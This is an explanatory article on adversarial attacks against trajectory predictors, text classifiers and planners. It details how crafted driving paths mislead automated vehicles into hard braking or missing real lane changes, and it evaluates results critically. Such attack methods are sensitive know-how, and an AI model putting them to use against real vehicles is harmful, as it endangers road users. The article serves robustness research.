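# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction, sentiment analysis and planning models, and how far the vulnerability extends beyond image classifiers

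## What adversarial examples are outside image classification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a system give a wrong or harmful output. The best-known examples are photographs with slightly altered pixel values, but a car's driving path can also be one. A car staying in its lane beside an automated vehicle can make small shifts in position and speed that cause the automated vehicle to predict a lane change and brake hard to make room. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, computed a path with this effect and reproduced the attack in a simulator on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. In their scenario, the attacker only drives the nearby car and does not tamper with anything inside the automated vehicle.

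### One formula for many systems

Many papers use the term more narrowly, for a change so small that a person would hardly notice it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue against this usage in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They call an input adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, regardless of how much it differs from an original. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture, or films a television screen, so that the automatic copyright check fails to match it. Viewers can see the change and do not mind. Road traffic and written text are closer to this case than to invisible pixel noise, because a car may drift visibly within its lane, or a film review may contain a typing error, without anyone suspecting an attack.

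The limits on the attacker make up the allowed set, written S. It contains all the changes that the attacker may make, such as moving each point of a path by at most one metre. Let f be the system, x the original input, y the correct output and L a loss, meaning a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker then looks for the perturbation d (the change to the input) that does the most damage:

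$$\max_{d \in S} \; L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their study of image attacks and defences on this maximisation, with an S that let each pixel value change by at most a fixed amount. But nothing in the formula refers to pixels. If x is a list of a car's past positions, d is a list of shifts in metres. If x is a sentence, "x + d" is shorthand for the sentence after editing. Nor does f have to be a neural network, or even learned. Gilmer and colleagues point out that hand-written classification rules, and people, can also fail on inputs that an opponent has designed.

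An attack is untargeted if any error will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one, such as a predicted swerve to the left. In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises how close the output comes to that error. A common summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal. Both kinds of attack are made on a model that has finished training. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, call such attacks evasion and reserve the word poisoning for tampering with the training data. NIST, the US standards institute, also lists the two separately in its March 2025 taxonomy.

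The formula keeps y fixed, which is reasonable for images because two photographs that nobody can tell apart almost certainly have the same correct label. In other domains, changing the input can also change the correct answer. A car that swerves may really be about to change lanes. Editing "the film was good" into "the film was dull" changes the sentiment, so a classifier should change its label. An obstacle on the road can make every possible route longer, including the best one. In each case, the loss against the old y goes up although the system has made no mistake, so a large reported effect means little until the experimenters have checked that the old answer still holds.

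### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The search methods come mostly from work on images, although attacks on learned models are older. Xu and colleagues cite tests of simple statistical classifiers from 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a deep image classifier output a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise does far less harm. In one test on handwritten digits, noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left accuracy at 51%, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large brought it to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step that moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction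 raises the loss. On the digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.25, this gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times and keeps the result inside the allowed set. The loop runs as follows:

1. Pick a random perturbation d inside S.
2. Run the model on x + d and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly.
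4. Change d by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If d has left S, move it back to the nearest point that S contains. This is the projection.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the loss no longer rises.

In symbols, with step size α and with Π for the projection:

$$d_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(d_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_d L(f(x+d_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

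Suppose that S allows each point of a path to move by up to one metre, and a step leaves one point 1.2 metres from its original position. The projection moves that point back to one metre, and the next round starts from there. The method is called descent even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Training uses the same kind of gradient to lower the loss, adjusting the model's parameters while the inputs stay fixed. The attack instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

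PGD finds a good local perturbation in S, but not necessarily the worst one, so a failed run does not prove that a model is safe. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search 100,000 times from random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from two small image datasets. Researchers have to test separately whether driving paths behave the same way, and the loop does not run in this form on text.

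The loop also requires access to the model's internals. Whether the attacker has that access is therefore part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and uses them to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Xu and colleagues consider this the more practical case, since companies rarely publish their parameters. A black-box attacker can still search by trial, for example with particle swarm optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues use. This method keeps a small group of candidate perturbations (ten, in their tests), scores each one by querying the predictor, and shifts the group towards the best candidates so far.

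An attacker who lacks access to a model's internals can use transfer, in which an attack computed for one model also succeeds on another. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting inputs to the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a substitute, a simple logistic regression, with 800 queries to each service, and the inputs they crafted on it made Amazon's classifier err 96% of the time and Google's 89%. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that attackers who train a substitute on their own data depend partly on luck, while those who query the target and train the substitute to copy its answers can raise the transfer rate with more effort.

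Without such copying, transfer rates can be low and depend on the pair of models. When Szegedy and colleagues fed examples computed for one small digit network to a slightly larger one, the larger network misclassified 6.6% of them; in the other direction, the rate was 20.3%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Transfer has to be measured differently for systems that do not output labels. Zhang and colleagues divide the prediction error on the target model by the error on the model they attacked, and among three predictors this ratio ranged from 15.5% to 64.7%.

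### What the three kinds of system take in and put out

An automated vehicle runs a chain of software stages at short intervals. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering, acceleration and braking. Zhang and colleagues count prediction as part of perception, as they say Apollo and a similar system called Autoware do, but the predictor is a separate model with its own inputs, and an attacker can target it alone. In the lane-change case, the predictor received accurate positions, and the planner followed its rules by stopping short of the point where the other car's predicted path crossed its own. The vehicle braked dangerously because the forecast was wrong, and that was the only faulty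 output in the chain.

A trajectory predictor is the model that makes this forecast. It takes in the recent positions of the road users around the vehicle, sometimes with their headings or a map, and puts out their future positions. On Apolloscape, one of the driving datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, it receives six positions per road user, recorded at two per second, and has to supply the next six. It outputs no label that could be right or wrong, so researchers measure distance. If $p_t$ is the predicted position at step t, $s_t$ the true one and T the number of predicted steps, the average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE) are

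$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - s_T \rVert$$

A forecast that misses by one, two and three metres at three successive steps has an ADE of two metres and an FDE of three. Neither metric measures the direction of the miss, which can determine whether anyone is in danger. A forecast that places a car two metres too far ahead still has it in its own lane, but one that places it two metres too far left may put it in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the miss in each of four directions. They treat an average miss of more than half a lane width (1.85 metres in their data) as likely to affect the vehicle's decisions, a threshold they judged from their case studies.

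A sentiment classifier labels a text, such as a film review, as positive, negative or neutral. It fails when a reader who understands the text would choose a different label. Readers need context to choose the right label. *Class 5*, Team Nematode's course notes on attacks beyond images, gives the example "The movie was hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film.

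The plain PGD loop also doesn't work on text. The model converts each word or letter into a list of numbers, and the gradient exists for those numbers, but a small step along it usually gives numbers that match no real word or letter. Attackers instead use the gradient to estimate which real replacement would raise the loss most. Xu and colleagues describe one such method, HotFlip, applied to a classifier that sorts news by topic. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a P moved a report about the South African township of Soweto from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. A reader will notice the odd letter but still know what the report is about.

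A planner chooses a path or a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Its inputs are the present state, the goal and a description of the surroundings, which in a vehicle includes the forecasts for other road users. Route finders and programs that choose moves in chess or Go are also planners. There are usually many acceptable plans, so distance from one correct answer is a poor measure of failure. A better loss measures what goes wrong when the plan is carried out, whether that is a collision, a goal not reached, or a route much longer than another that was open at the time. Many planners compare separate alternatives, so a slight change to the input either leaves the chosen route unchanged or switches it to a different one, and there is no gradient to follow between the two.

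A planner's actions also change what it observes next. When the vehicle brakes, the gaps around it change, and the next plan starts from those gaps. A better plan may replace a bad one within a fraction of a second, or the bad one may create a situation that no later plan can repair. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions affect its later observations, rather than a test on recorded data.

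The table sets the three systems beside image classifiers.

| System | Allowed set | Can the attacker use gradients directly? | How one recognises a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Small changes to pixel values | Yes | The label differs from what the picture shows |
| Trajectory predictor | Paths that a real car could drive | Usually, since positions are continuous | The forecast lies far from the path the car then takes, in a direction that matters |
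| Sentiment classifier | Replaced, added or deleted letters and words | No, only to rank possible edits | The label changes though the meaning has not |
| Planner | Added or moved obstacles, altered states or forecasts | Sometimes for learned planners, rarely for search | The plan is unsafe, or much worse than another that was available |

Missing gradients slow attackers down but often don't stop them. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, has no usable gradient, but it was the most vulnerable type of model in the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues. It misclassified 47% to 89% of the adversarial digits, depending on the type of model used to craft them, while a deep neural network misclassified 0.8% to 38%. The last column of the table causes more trouble, because researchers testing a predictor, a text classifier or a planner must first establish what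 the right output would have been after the change, whereas in an image experiment they can just count changed labels.

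## How a crafted driving path misleads a trajectory predictor

A trajectory predictor forecasts a car's path from its recent movement, so whoever drives the car controls part of the predictor's input. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker computes a misleading path in advance. This requires either the predictor's parameters or a copy of the predictor that the attacker can query. It also requires a guess at what the surrounding traffic will do, because the predictor uses nearby vehicles' positions too. The car must then follow the path exactly, and the team suggest that software could steer it.

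Having to guess how the surrounding traffic will move weakens the attack only slightly. In 75 scenarios from the Apolloscape dataset, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker see only the first three seconds and estimate everyone else's next three with GRIP++, one of the predictors they tested. The resulting forecast errors were 95% as large as with perfect knowledge of the traffic. Deleting half or all of the other road users from the scenes made no clear difference either. Other traffic has little effect because the forecast for a car depends mostly on that car's own past path, which the attacker controls.

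### The limits on the path

The computation starts from a recorded drive and shifts the observed positions of one car. Values the model derives from those positions, such as speed, change too. By default, each position can shift by at most one metre. Lanes in the datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift one metre to either side without leaving it.

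The altered path must also keep the car's speed, its acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes within three standard deviations of the mean. The team calculated these limits separately for each dataset. The check includes three recorded points on either side of the altered stretch, so that the car does not jump where the altered and recorded paths meet.

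These limits differ widely between datasets. Acceleration along the road may reach 1.5 m/s² in NGSIM, recorded on highways, and 2.6 m/s² in nuScenes, recorded on city streets. In Apolloscape, also urban, the limit is 9.9 m/s², roughly the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road, so an attacker can vary the car's speed far more abruptly. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) object that dataset statistics are too coarse to determine which paths a real car can drive.

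When a candidate path breaks a limit, the attack shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor. It looks for the largest θ between 0 and 1 for which the path H + θd satisfies every limit, where H is the recorded positions and d is the perturbation. Suppose one point has moved by 1.25 metres and the others by 0.5 metres. The largest θ that satisfies the one-metre cap is 0.8, which reduces the first point's displacement to one metre and the others' to 0.4 metres. Ordinary projection would have moved only the point that exceeded the cap. Shrinking everything together preserves the shape of the manoeuvre, but it also weakens parts that were within the limits.

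### The objective and the search

The attacker has to choose what kind of error to maximise. Zhang and colleagues offer six choices. Two are the average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE). The other four measure how far the forecast lies to the left, right, front or rear of the true path. With $p_t - s_t$ for the miss at step t, as in the formula for ADE, and $r_t$ for an arrow of length one pointing in the chosen direction, the directional deviation is

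$$D_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - s_t)\cdot r_t$$

The dot product keeps only the part of the prediction error that lies along the direction vector. The team define "forward" at each step as the direction from the car's true position to its next true position. If every predicted position is two metres to the left of the true one and half a metre ahead of it, the leftward deviation is 2 metres, the rightward deviation is −2 metres and the forward deviation is 0.5 metres.

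Leftward deviation is signed, so errors to the left and right cancel when averaged. On unaltered Apolloscape paths, GRIP++ has an ADE of almost two metres but an average leftward deviation of about one centimetre, because its ordinary errors fall evenly on both sides. An attack on leftward deviation has to push them all in the same direction.

The full objective averages the chosen error f over K forecasts in a row:

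$$\max_{d}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(P_k, F_k)$$

Here $P_k$ is the k-th forecast and $F_k$ is the future path it should have matched. In most of the experiments K is 1, so the attacker needs to spoil only one forecast. The "true" future is then the path the car drove in the recording, although a car on the altered path might not have been able to continue that way. According to *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), only one later method produces realistic paths and also preserves the car's original behaviour.

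With access to the model's parameters, the team search for a perturbation using a modified form of projected gradient descent (PGD). They shrink the whole perturbation instead of projecting it, and they replace the fixed steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step. They stop after at most 100 rounds and keep the best perturbation. Some predictors contain operations with no usable gradient, so the team use particle swarm optimisation for those.

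Small shifts in a car's observed positions can cause much larger errors in the forecast. A crude predictor might extend the car's most recent movement in a straight line, using positions half a second apart. If the attacker moves the last observed position 0.2 metres to the left and leaves the one before it alone, the car seems to be drifting left at 0.4 metres per second. Three seconds ahead, the forecast is 1.4 metres too far left, seven times the original shift. Real predictors are more elaborate, but one of the three in the study, FQA, relies mainly on the last two positions. The computed paths also change acceleration often, which is rare in the smooth driving that makes up most of the training data.

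### How large the errors were

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on 100 randomly chosen scenarios from each of three datasets. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ also uses each car's heading, and Trajectron++ adds physical dynamics and, where available, a map. Only nuScenes has maps, so the team ran Trajectron++ on that dataset both with and without them, giving ten combinations in all. Trajectron++ predicts several possible futures with probabilities, and the team scored the most probable one.

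The table gives the average displacement error in metres before and after a white-box attack on a single forecast.

| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | no map available | no map available | 2.69 → 6.81 |

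The team report that ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150% on average, but the increases varied widely. By the figures in the table, ADE rose by 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM and by 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. The percentage increase also depends on how accurate the forecast was before the attack. On unaltered NGSIM paths, GRIP++'s forecasts already lagged 5.3 metres behind the real cars on average, and an attack meant to push them ahead of the cars still left them 3.8 metres behind.

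Low error on ordinary driving did not guarantee low error under attack. On Apolloscape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ was the most accurate model before the attack, but FQA had a smaller error than Trajectron++ afterwards. The team attribute this to FQA's dependence on the last two positions, which means an attacker gains nothing by changing earlier ones. Trajectron++ uses more of the path, so an attacker can change more positions that affect its prediction.

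The effect of a map is harder to judge. The paper reports that adding a map lowered the ADE of Trajectron++ by 22% on original paths and 31% on altered ones, and concludes that the map makes the model less sensitive to the attack. The values in its table, however, give reductions of 49% and 22%, which means the map helps less on altered paths. The model with a map still has the smaller error in both conditions, but the attack multiplies its error by 2.5, compared with 1.6 for the model without a map. Whether the map counts as a protection therefore depends on whether one compares the size of the error under attack or the factor by which the attack increases it.

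The attacks produced an average deviation of 2.03 metres when they aimed sideways and 3.84 metres when they aimed along the road. In 62.2% of attacks, the deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. A sideways deviation of that size may put the car in the next lane. It matters less along the road, where a car at 15 metres per second covers 1.85 metres in an eighth of a second. The team do not report the percentage for sideways attacks alone.

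The predictors in these tests date from 2022 or earlier. In their paper on *STEP*, a software platform for comparing predictors, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) report that newer predictors are also vulnerable to attacks by a nearby road user.

### Smaller shifts and longer attacks

All of these figures are for one forecast. An automated vehicle makes a new forecast at every time step, so a single bad one may be replaced before the vehicle has reacted much to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also attacked up to three seconds of consecutive forecasts, which on Apolloscape means six in a row. The attacker must then alter eleven positions, and because most of them feed into several forecasts, a shift that worsens one forecast may improve the next.

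They also tested tighter caps on the shifts. Both changes weakened the attack, as the Apolloscape results for the white-box version show.

| Attack | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Average sideways deviation | Share above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, shifts up to 1 m | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, shifts up to 0.2 m | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 27% |
| Three seconds of forecasts | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 22% |

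Cutting the cap to a fifth still left about half of the sideways deviation. A 20-centimetre shift within a lane looks normal, so this is the more worrying of the two results for anyone hoping to spot the attack by eye. The three-second result is closer to what a planner has to deal with. Over that period the attack still more than doubles the total error, but the sideways deviation averages less than one metre, and about one attack in five causes a deviation of more than half a lane.

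### Attacks without the model's internals

On Apolloscape, the black-box search produced errors very similar to those of PGD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the problem. Six positions with two coordinates each make twelve numbers, and the limits rule out most of their possible values. Ten candidates over 100 rounds, about a thousand trials, are enough to search such a space. For a small colour photograph, an attacker without gradients has to search over more than 100,000 numbers. Gradients did help keep the white-box perturbations smaller overall.

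Zhang and colleagues score transfer as the error on the second model divided by the error on the model they attacked, and average this ratio over the six measures. In their Apolloscape results below, each row is the model that received the paths.

| Model that received the path | Path computed for FQA | Path computed for GRIP++ | Path computed for Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
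| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

An entry of 60.8% does not mean that 60.8% of the attacks worked. The second model makes errors even without an attack, so a path that had no effect would still score above zero. Going by the average errors the team report, that score would be about 7 or 8% on Trajectron++, so the actual scores of 15.5% and 16.5% show weak transfer. FQA is much easier to mislead with paths computed for other models, possibly because disturbing the last two positions harms any predictor that extends recent movement.

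The team also reports that 90.25% of transferred paths raised the error above its normal level. This is closer to a success rate, but it includes rises of only a few centimetres. The team suggests that Trajectron++ is resistant because it uses more features of the path than the other two models, so a perturbation built on fewer features cannot reproduce the full error. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

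### A lane change that never happens

A worked case from Apolloscape, using GRIP++ as the predictor, shows most clearly how a bad forecast can lead to a dangerous action. Another car is driving alongside the automated vehicle, and GRIP++'s forecast of the other car's path deviates to the left by 0.18 metres on average. Zhang and colleagues search for a path for that car that maximises the leftward deviation over three seconds, shifting the car by at most half a metre. The average deviation rises to 1.27 metres, about seven times as much.

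In the first three forecasts, the other car's predicted path now crosses the automated vehicle's planned path. The team worked out the vehicle's response from planning rules like those in the published code of Baidu Apollo. Under these rules, the vehicle tries to stop before the crossing point, which requires a deceleration of 12 m/s². That exceeds both the software's limit for normal driving and the acceleration of gravity, and few cars could brake so hard on ordinary tyres. A real vehicle would probably brake as hard as it could and stop later than planned. On a highway, a following driver might not react in time.

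The deviation of 1.27 metres is well below the 1.85 metres, half a lane width, that the team treat as likely to affect the vehicle's decisions. The vehicle braked because two paths crossed, which depends on how close the cars are and the angle of the predicted path. A small error when cars are close together can be worse than a large one on an empty road. The share of attacks that exceed half a lane width is therefore a rough measure of danger, and can overstate or understate it.

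Zhang and colleagues describe two more cases with the same predictor, this time with shifts of up to one metre. In the first, the crafted path hides another car's real move into the automated vehicle's lane. The predictor keeps forecasting a straight path, and the automated vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. In the second, a car about ten metres ahead drives at a slightly unsteady speed. The forecasts fall short of its real path by 2.99 metres on average, up from 0.22 metres, so the car seems about to brake and the automated vehicle slows down behind it. Hiding a real manoeuvre may be the more dangerous use of the attack, since it leaves the automated vehicle less time to react.

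In these three cases the vehicle did not drive. To test a complete system, the team ran Baidu Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Apollo's own predictor uses two seconds of movement recorded at ten positions per second, compared with two per second in Apolloscape. A crafted path again made the predictor forecast a lane change, and the simulated Apollo vehicle braked. The attack therefore works on a predictor from a real driving system, and the error can pass through that system's planner and affect how the vehicle moves.

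Zhang and colleagues describe one scenario and give no success rate, so how often this happens is unknown. They also report no braking force and no collision. In the supplement to their paper they write only that the vehicle braked, but on their project page, *Prediction-ADV*, they call it a hard brake. The attack was simulated, and nobody drove a physical car along the path. A real attacker would have to follow the path to within a few centimetres, and the automated vehicle's sensors would add measurement errors. How much of the attack would survive both is unknown.

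### Pedestrians who seem about to collide

An earlier attack used a different sign of failure. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, studied predictors that forecast how several pedestrians will walk through the same space. People rarely walk into each other, so a good forecast should rarely make them do so. The attack slightly alters one pedestrian's observed positions and succeeds if the predictor then puts that person within 0.2 metres of somebody else at any future step:

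$$\lVert \hat{y}_t^{\,j} - \hat{y}_t^{\,1} \rVert < 0.2 \text{ m} \quad \text{for some pedestrian } j \text{ and step } t$$

Here $\hat{y}_t^{\,1}$ is the predicted position of the altered pedestrian at step t and $\hat{y}_t^{\,j}$ is that of a neighbour. No observed position may move by more than 0.2 metres. The collision criterion does not use the recorded future, so it avoids the question of whether the recorded path is still correct after the change, provided one accepts that a predicted collision is always a mistake.

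The attacker must decide which two people should collide, and when. Pulling everyone together wastes effort on people who are far away. Targeting the pair and moment with the smallest predicted distance works better, but the nearest neighbour is not always the easiest to hit, because that person's predicted path may turn away. The final version gives every neighbour and time step a weight, and adjusts the weights together with the perturbation during the search. Near the end, almost all the weight is on one neighbour at one moment. The search runs PGD for up to 100 rounds and stops as soon as it finds a collision.

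Random noise raised the D-Pool predictor's collision rate from 7.3% to 17.6%. The attack that pulled everyone together raised it to 44.7%, the one that aimed at the nearest point to 84.8%, and the one with adjustable weights to 88.0%. The last two moved each position by only about 4 cm on average, compared with 20 cm for the noise. As with images, the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

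| Pedestrian predictor | Collision rate before | Collision rate under attack | Average shift per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

Saadatnejad and colleagues used different data for the last two models, so those models' lower rates do not show that they are more robust. Some of the predictors had learned some collision avoidance and moved a neighbour's forecast out of the way when the altered pedestrian came close. The attack had to work around these reactions. In one example, the team hid them from the attack during its search, and the attack failed to cause a collision.

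Transfer was strong among the four learned predictors, where paths computed for one caused collisions on another in 41% to 88% of cases. This result is easier to interpret than the one in the study of cars, because the team counted collisions on the second model. The fifth model, a hand-written social-force model that treats people as particles that repel each other, predicted collisions in at most 1.3% of cases.

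This comparison does not establish that learning is the source of the weakness. The team tested the social-force model only on paths computed to attack the learned models, not on paths computed to attack it. They also measured the one kind of error that its repulsion rule is designed to prevent. The social-force model forecasts human movement less accurately overall, and an attack on its ADE might have been more successful.

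The learned predictors depended heavily on the last observed position, and the attack put its largest shifts there, much as the FQA results would suggest. The attack doesn't require paths to be smooth, so some may contain small jerks that no pedestrian would make. Smoothing every path before it reached D-Pool reduced the collision rate under attack from 88.0% to 61.6%. The rate rose again to 72.0% when the attack took the smoothing into account during its search, so most of the effect does not depend on the jerks.

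A person is unlikely to alter their path by four centimetres to confuse a robot, and the paper presents its method mainly as a test of what the models have learned. Systems for locating people often err by more than 20 centimetres, according to the paper. The result for random noise suggests that sensor errors of that size will only occasionally point in a harmful direction, but the test shows that when they do, a few centimetres can be enough to mislead the model.

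### With only a yes or a no

The black-box search on cars still uses the whole forecast from every trial, and chooses the next trial based on the size of the error. An attack published in March 2026 uses only whether each query made the forecast wrong enough to count as a success.

The attack aims either to make the predictor forecast a false manoeuvre or to make its forecast less accurate in general. The first succeeds if the forecast deviates by at least two metres to the left or right, or three metres to the front or rear. The second succeeds if the ADE or FDE exceeds a fixed threshold, which for ADE is 3.5 metres on Apolloscape and 7.5 metres on nuScenes.

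PGD starts near the recorded path and looks for the largest error that the limits allow. The newer attack starts with a random path that differs grossly from the recording but already fools the predictor, then tries to bring it closer to the recording without losing the effect. Each round takes a sideways step, to explore other paths at a similar distance from the recording, and then a small step towards the recording. If the new path still fools the predictor, the attack continues from there. If not, the path has crossed the boundary between success and failure, and the attack adjusts its steps and tries again. The path moves along this boundary until the steps become negligible or the search reaches its limit of rounds.

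In one example on Apolloscape, the starting path had a mean squared distance of 9.48 from the recorded one. The distance fell to 1.20 after 24 queries but took 2,007 queries to reach 0.29, so an attacker who can accept a more conspicuous path needs far fewer queries.

The developers tested the attack on GRIP++ and Trajectron++, with 100 scenarios per dataset. The search sets no limits on speed or acceleration, but an attack counts as successful only if the final path also passes a check against a model of vehicle motion. For faked manoeuvres, attacks succeeded 76% to 81% of the time against the predictors without a map, and 41% of the time against Trajectron++ with one. This is better evidence that a map helps than the error figures from 2022, because success required the same deviation for every model.

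For the second goal, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. This factor depends partly on the chosen threshold, because the search stops trying to increase the error once it has passed the threshold. A higher threshold would have given a higher factor. For Trajectron++ with a map, the average ADE under attack was 4.05 metres on nuScenes, far short of the required 7.5 metres, so many of those attacks must have failed. On Apolloscape, where the threshold was lower, the share of forecasts that placed a car off the road rose from about 2% to between 24% and 28%.

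The developers also report better results than with particle swarm search. However, they ran their own attack first and then limited the other methods to perturbations within the bounds it had found, which may have favoured their attack.

The attack is less practical than its need for only a yes or a no suggests, because the attacker must still find out whether the forecast deviated by two metres, and an automated vehicle does not show its forecast to the cars around it. An attacker could watch for braking instead, but braking has many other causes, and nobody can repeat the same traffic scene a thousand times on a public road. The attacker would more plausibly run the search off the road on a copy of the driving software, and anyone with a copy can usually read the full forecast as well.

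## Keeping the crafted path drivable and the error measure fair

The attacks on cars described so far shift a car's recorded positions and then compare the forecast with the path the car drove in the recording. A real vehicle may be unable to drive through the shifted points, in which case the predictor has received an input that no road user could produce. Even a drivable path may leave the car at a speed or in a direction from which it can no longer continue as it did in the recording. A forecast that departs from the recording may then be correct but still count as an error.

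### Changing the controls instead of the positions

AdvDO, the attack by Cao and colleagues, addresses drivability by changing only what a driver can change, namely acceleration and steering. It expresses steering as curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the turn, so a curvature of 0.02 per metre is a bend with a radius of 50 metres. A vehicle model then turns accelerations and curvatures into positions. If the car at step t has position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, and the attacker chooses acceleration a and curvature κ, the model computes the state one time step Δt later, marked here with primes:

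$$x' = x + v\,\Delta t\,\cos\theta, \qquad y' = y + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta$$

$$\theta' = \theta + \kappa\,v\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v + a\,\Delta t$$

Suppose a car drives along the x-axis at 10 m/s, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and the attacker chooses an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a curvature of 0.02 per metre. After one step the speed is 10.1 m/s and the heading has turned by 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 radians (about one degree). The car has moved one metre forward but not sideways, because the position update uses the old heading. The next step takes it another 1.01 metres forward and 2 centimetres to the left. If the attacker holds both controls for a full second, the car ends up about one metre to the left. The attacker can't move a single point on its own, since each control affects all the later positions.

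The equations are differentiable, so the gradient of the forecast error passes back through the positions to the controls, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can adjust the controls instead of the positions. The nuScenes dataset has only two positions per second, too few to estimate acceleration and curvature well, so Cao and colleagues first reconstruct a denser path. They draw straight lines between the recorded positions, then adjust the controls until the modelled car passes through those positions within the limits of a real vehicle. The attack starts from these controls. Its objective rewards forecast error and penalises exceeding the vehicle's limits, coming close to other cars, and straying from the original path, with a tolerance of one metre.

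### What the drivable paths did

The team attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a predictor that directly relates each road user's state at one time to other road users' states at other times. They tested each predictor with and without a map on 150 nuScenes scenes, using two seconds of observed movement to forecast the next six. One version of the attack fixes the car's state at the start of the observed path, so the car may be in a different place, or moving differently, when the predictor makes its forecast. The other fixes the car's state at the time of the forecast and changes only how the car got there. For comparison, the team ran the position-shifting search of Zhang and colleagues in its original form and with limits taken from real vehicles.

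The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

| Predictor | No attack | Original search | Search with vehicle limits | AdvDO, current state fixed | AdvDO, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
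| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With the starting state fixed, ADE rose by 70% to 85%. Cao and colleagues summarise their results as a rise of more than 50% in general error metrics and 37% in planning-aware ones, although the final displacement error (FDE) of AgentFormer without a map rose by only 25%. Planning-aware metrics give more weight to a forecast error if the automated vehicle's plan is sensitive to that forecast. The smaller rise in these metrics suggests that some of the added error made little difference to the plan.

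Under realistic limits, the older search lost almost all its effect and raised ADE by at most 3%. Drivable paths can still be harmful, because AdvDO obeys such limits too and does far more damage. The older search probably leaves much of the allowed perturbation unused, because it shrinks the whole perturbation at once.

To check that the paths looked normal, the team showed 50 of them, drawn on a map, to five licensed drivers. On average, the drivers thought that about two of the 50 broke a traffic rule.

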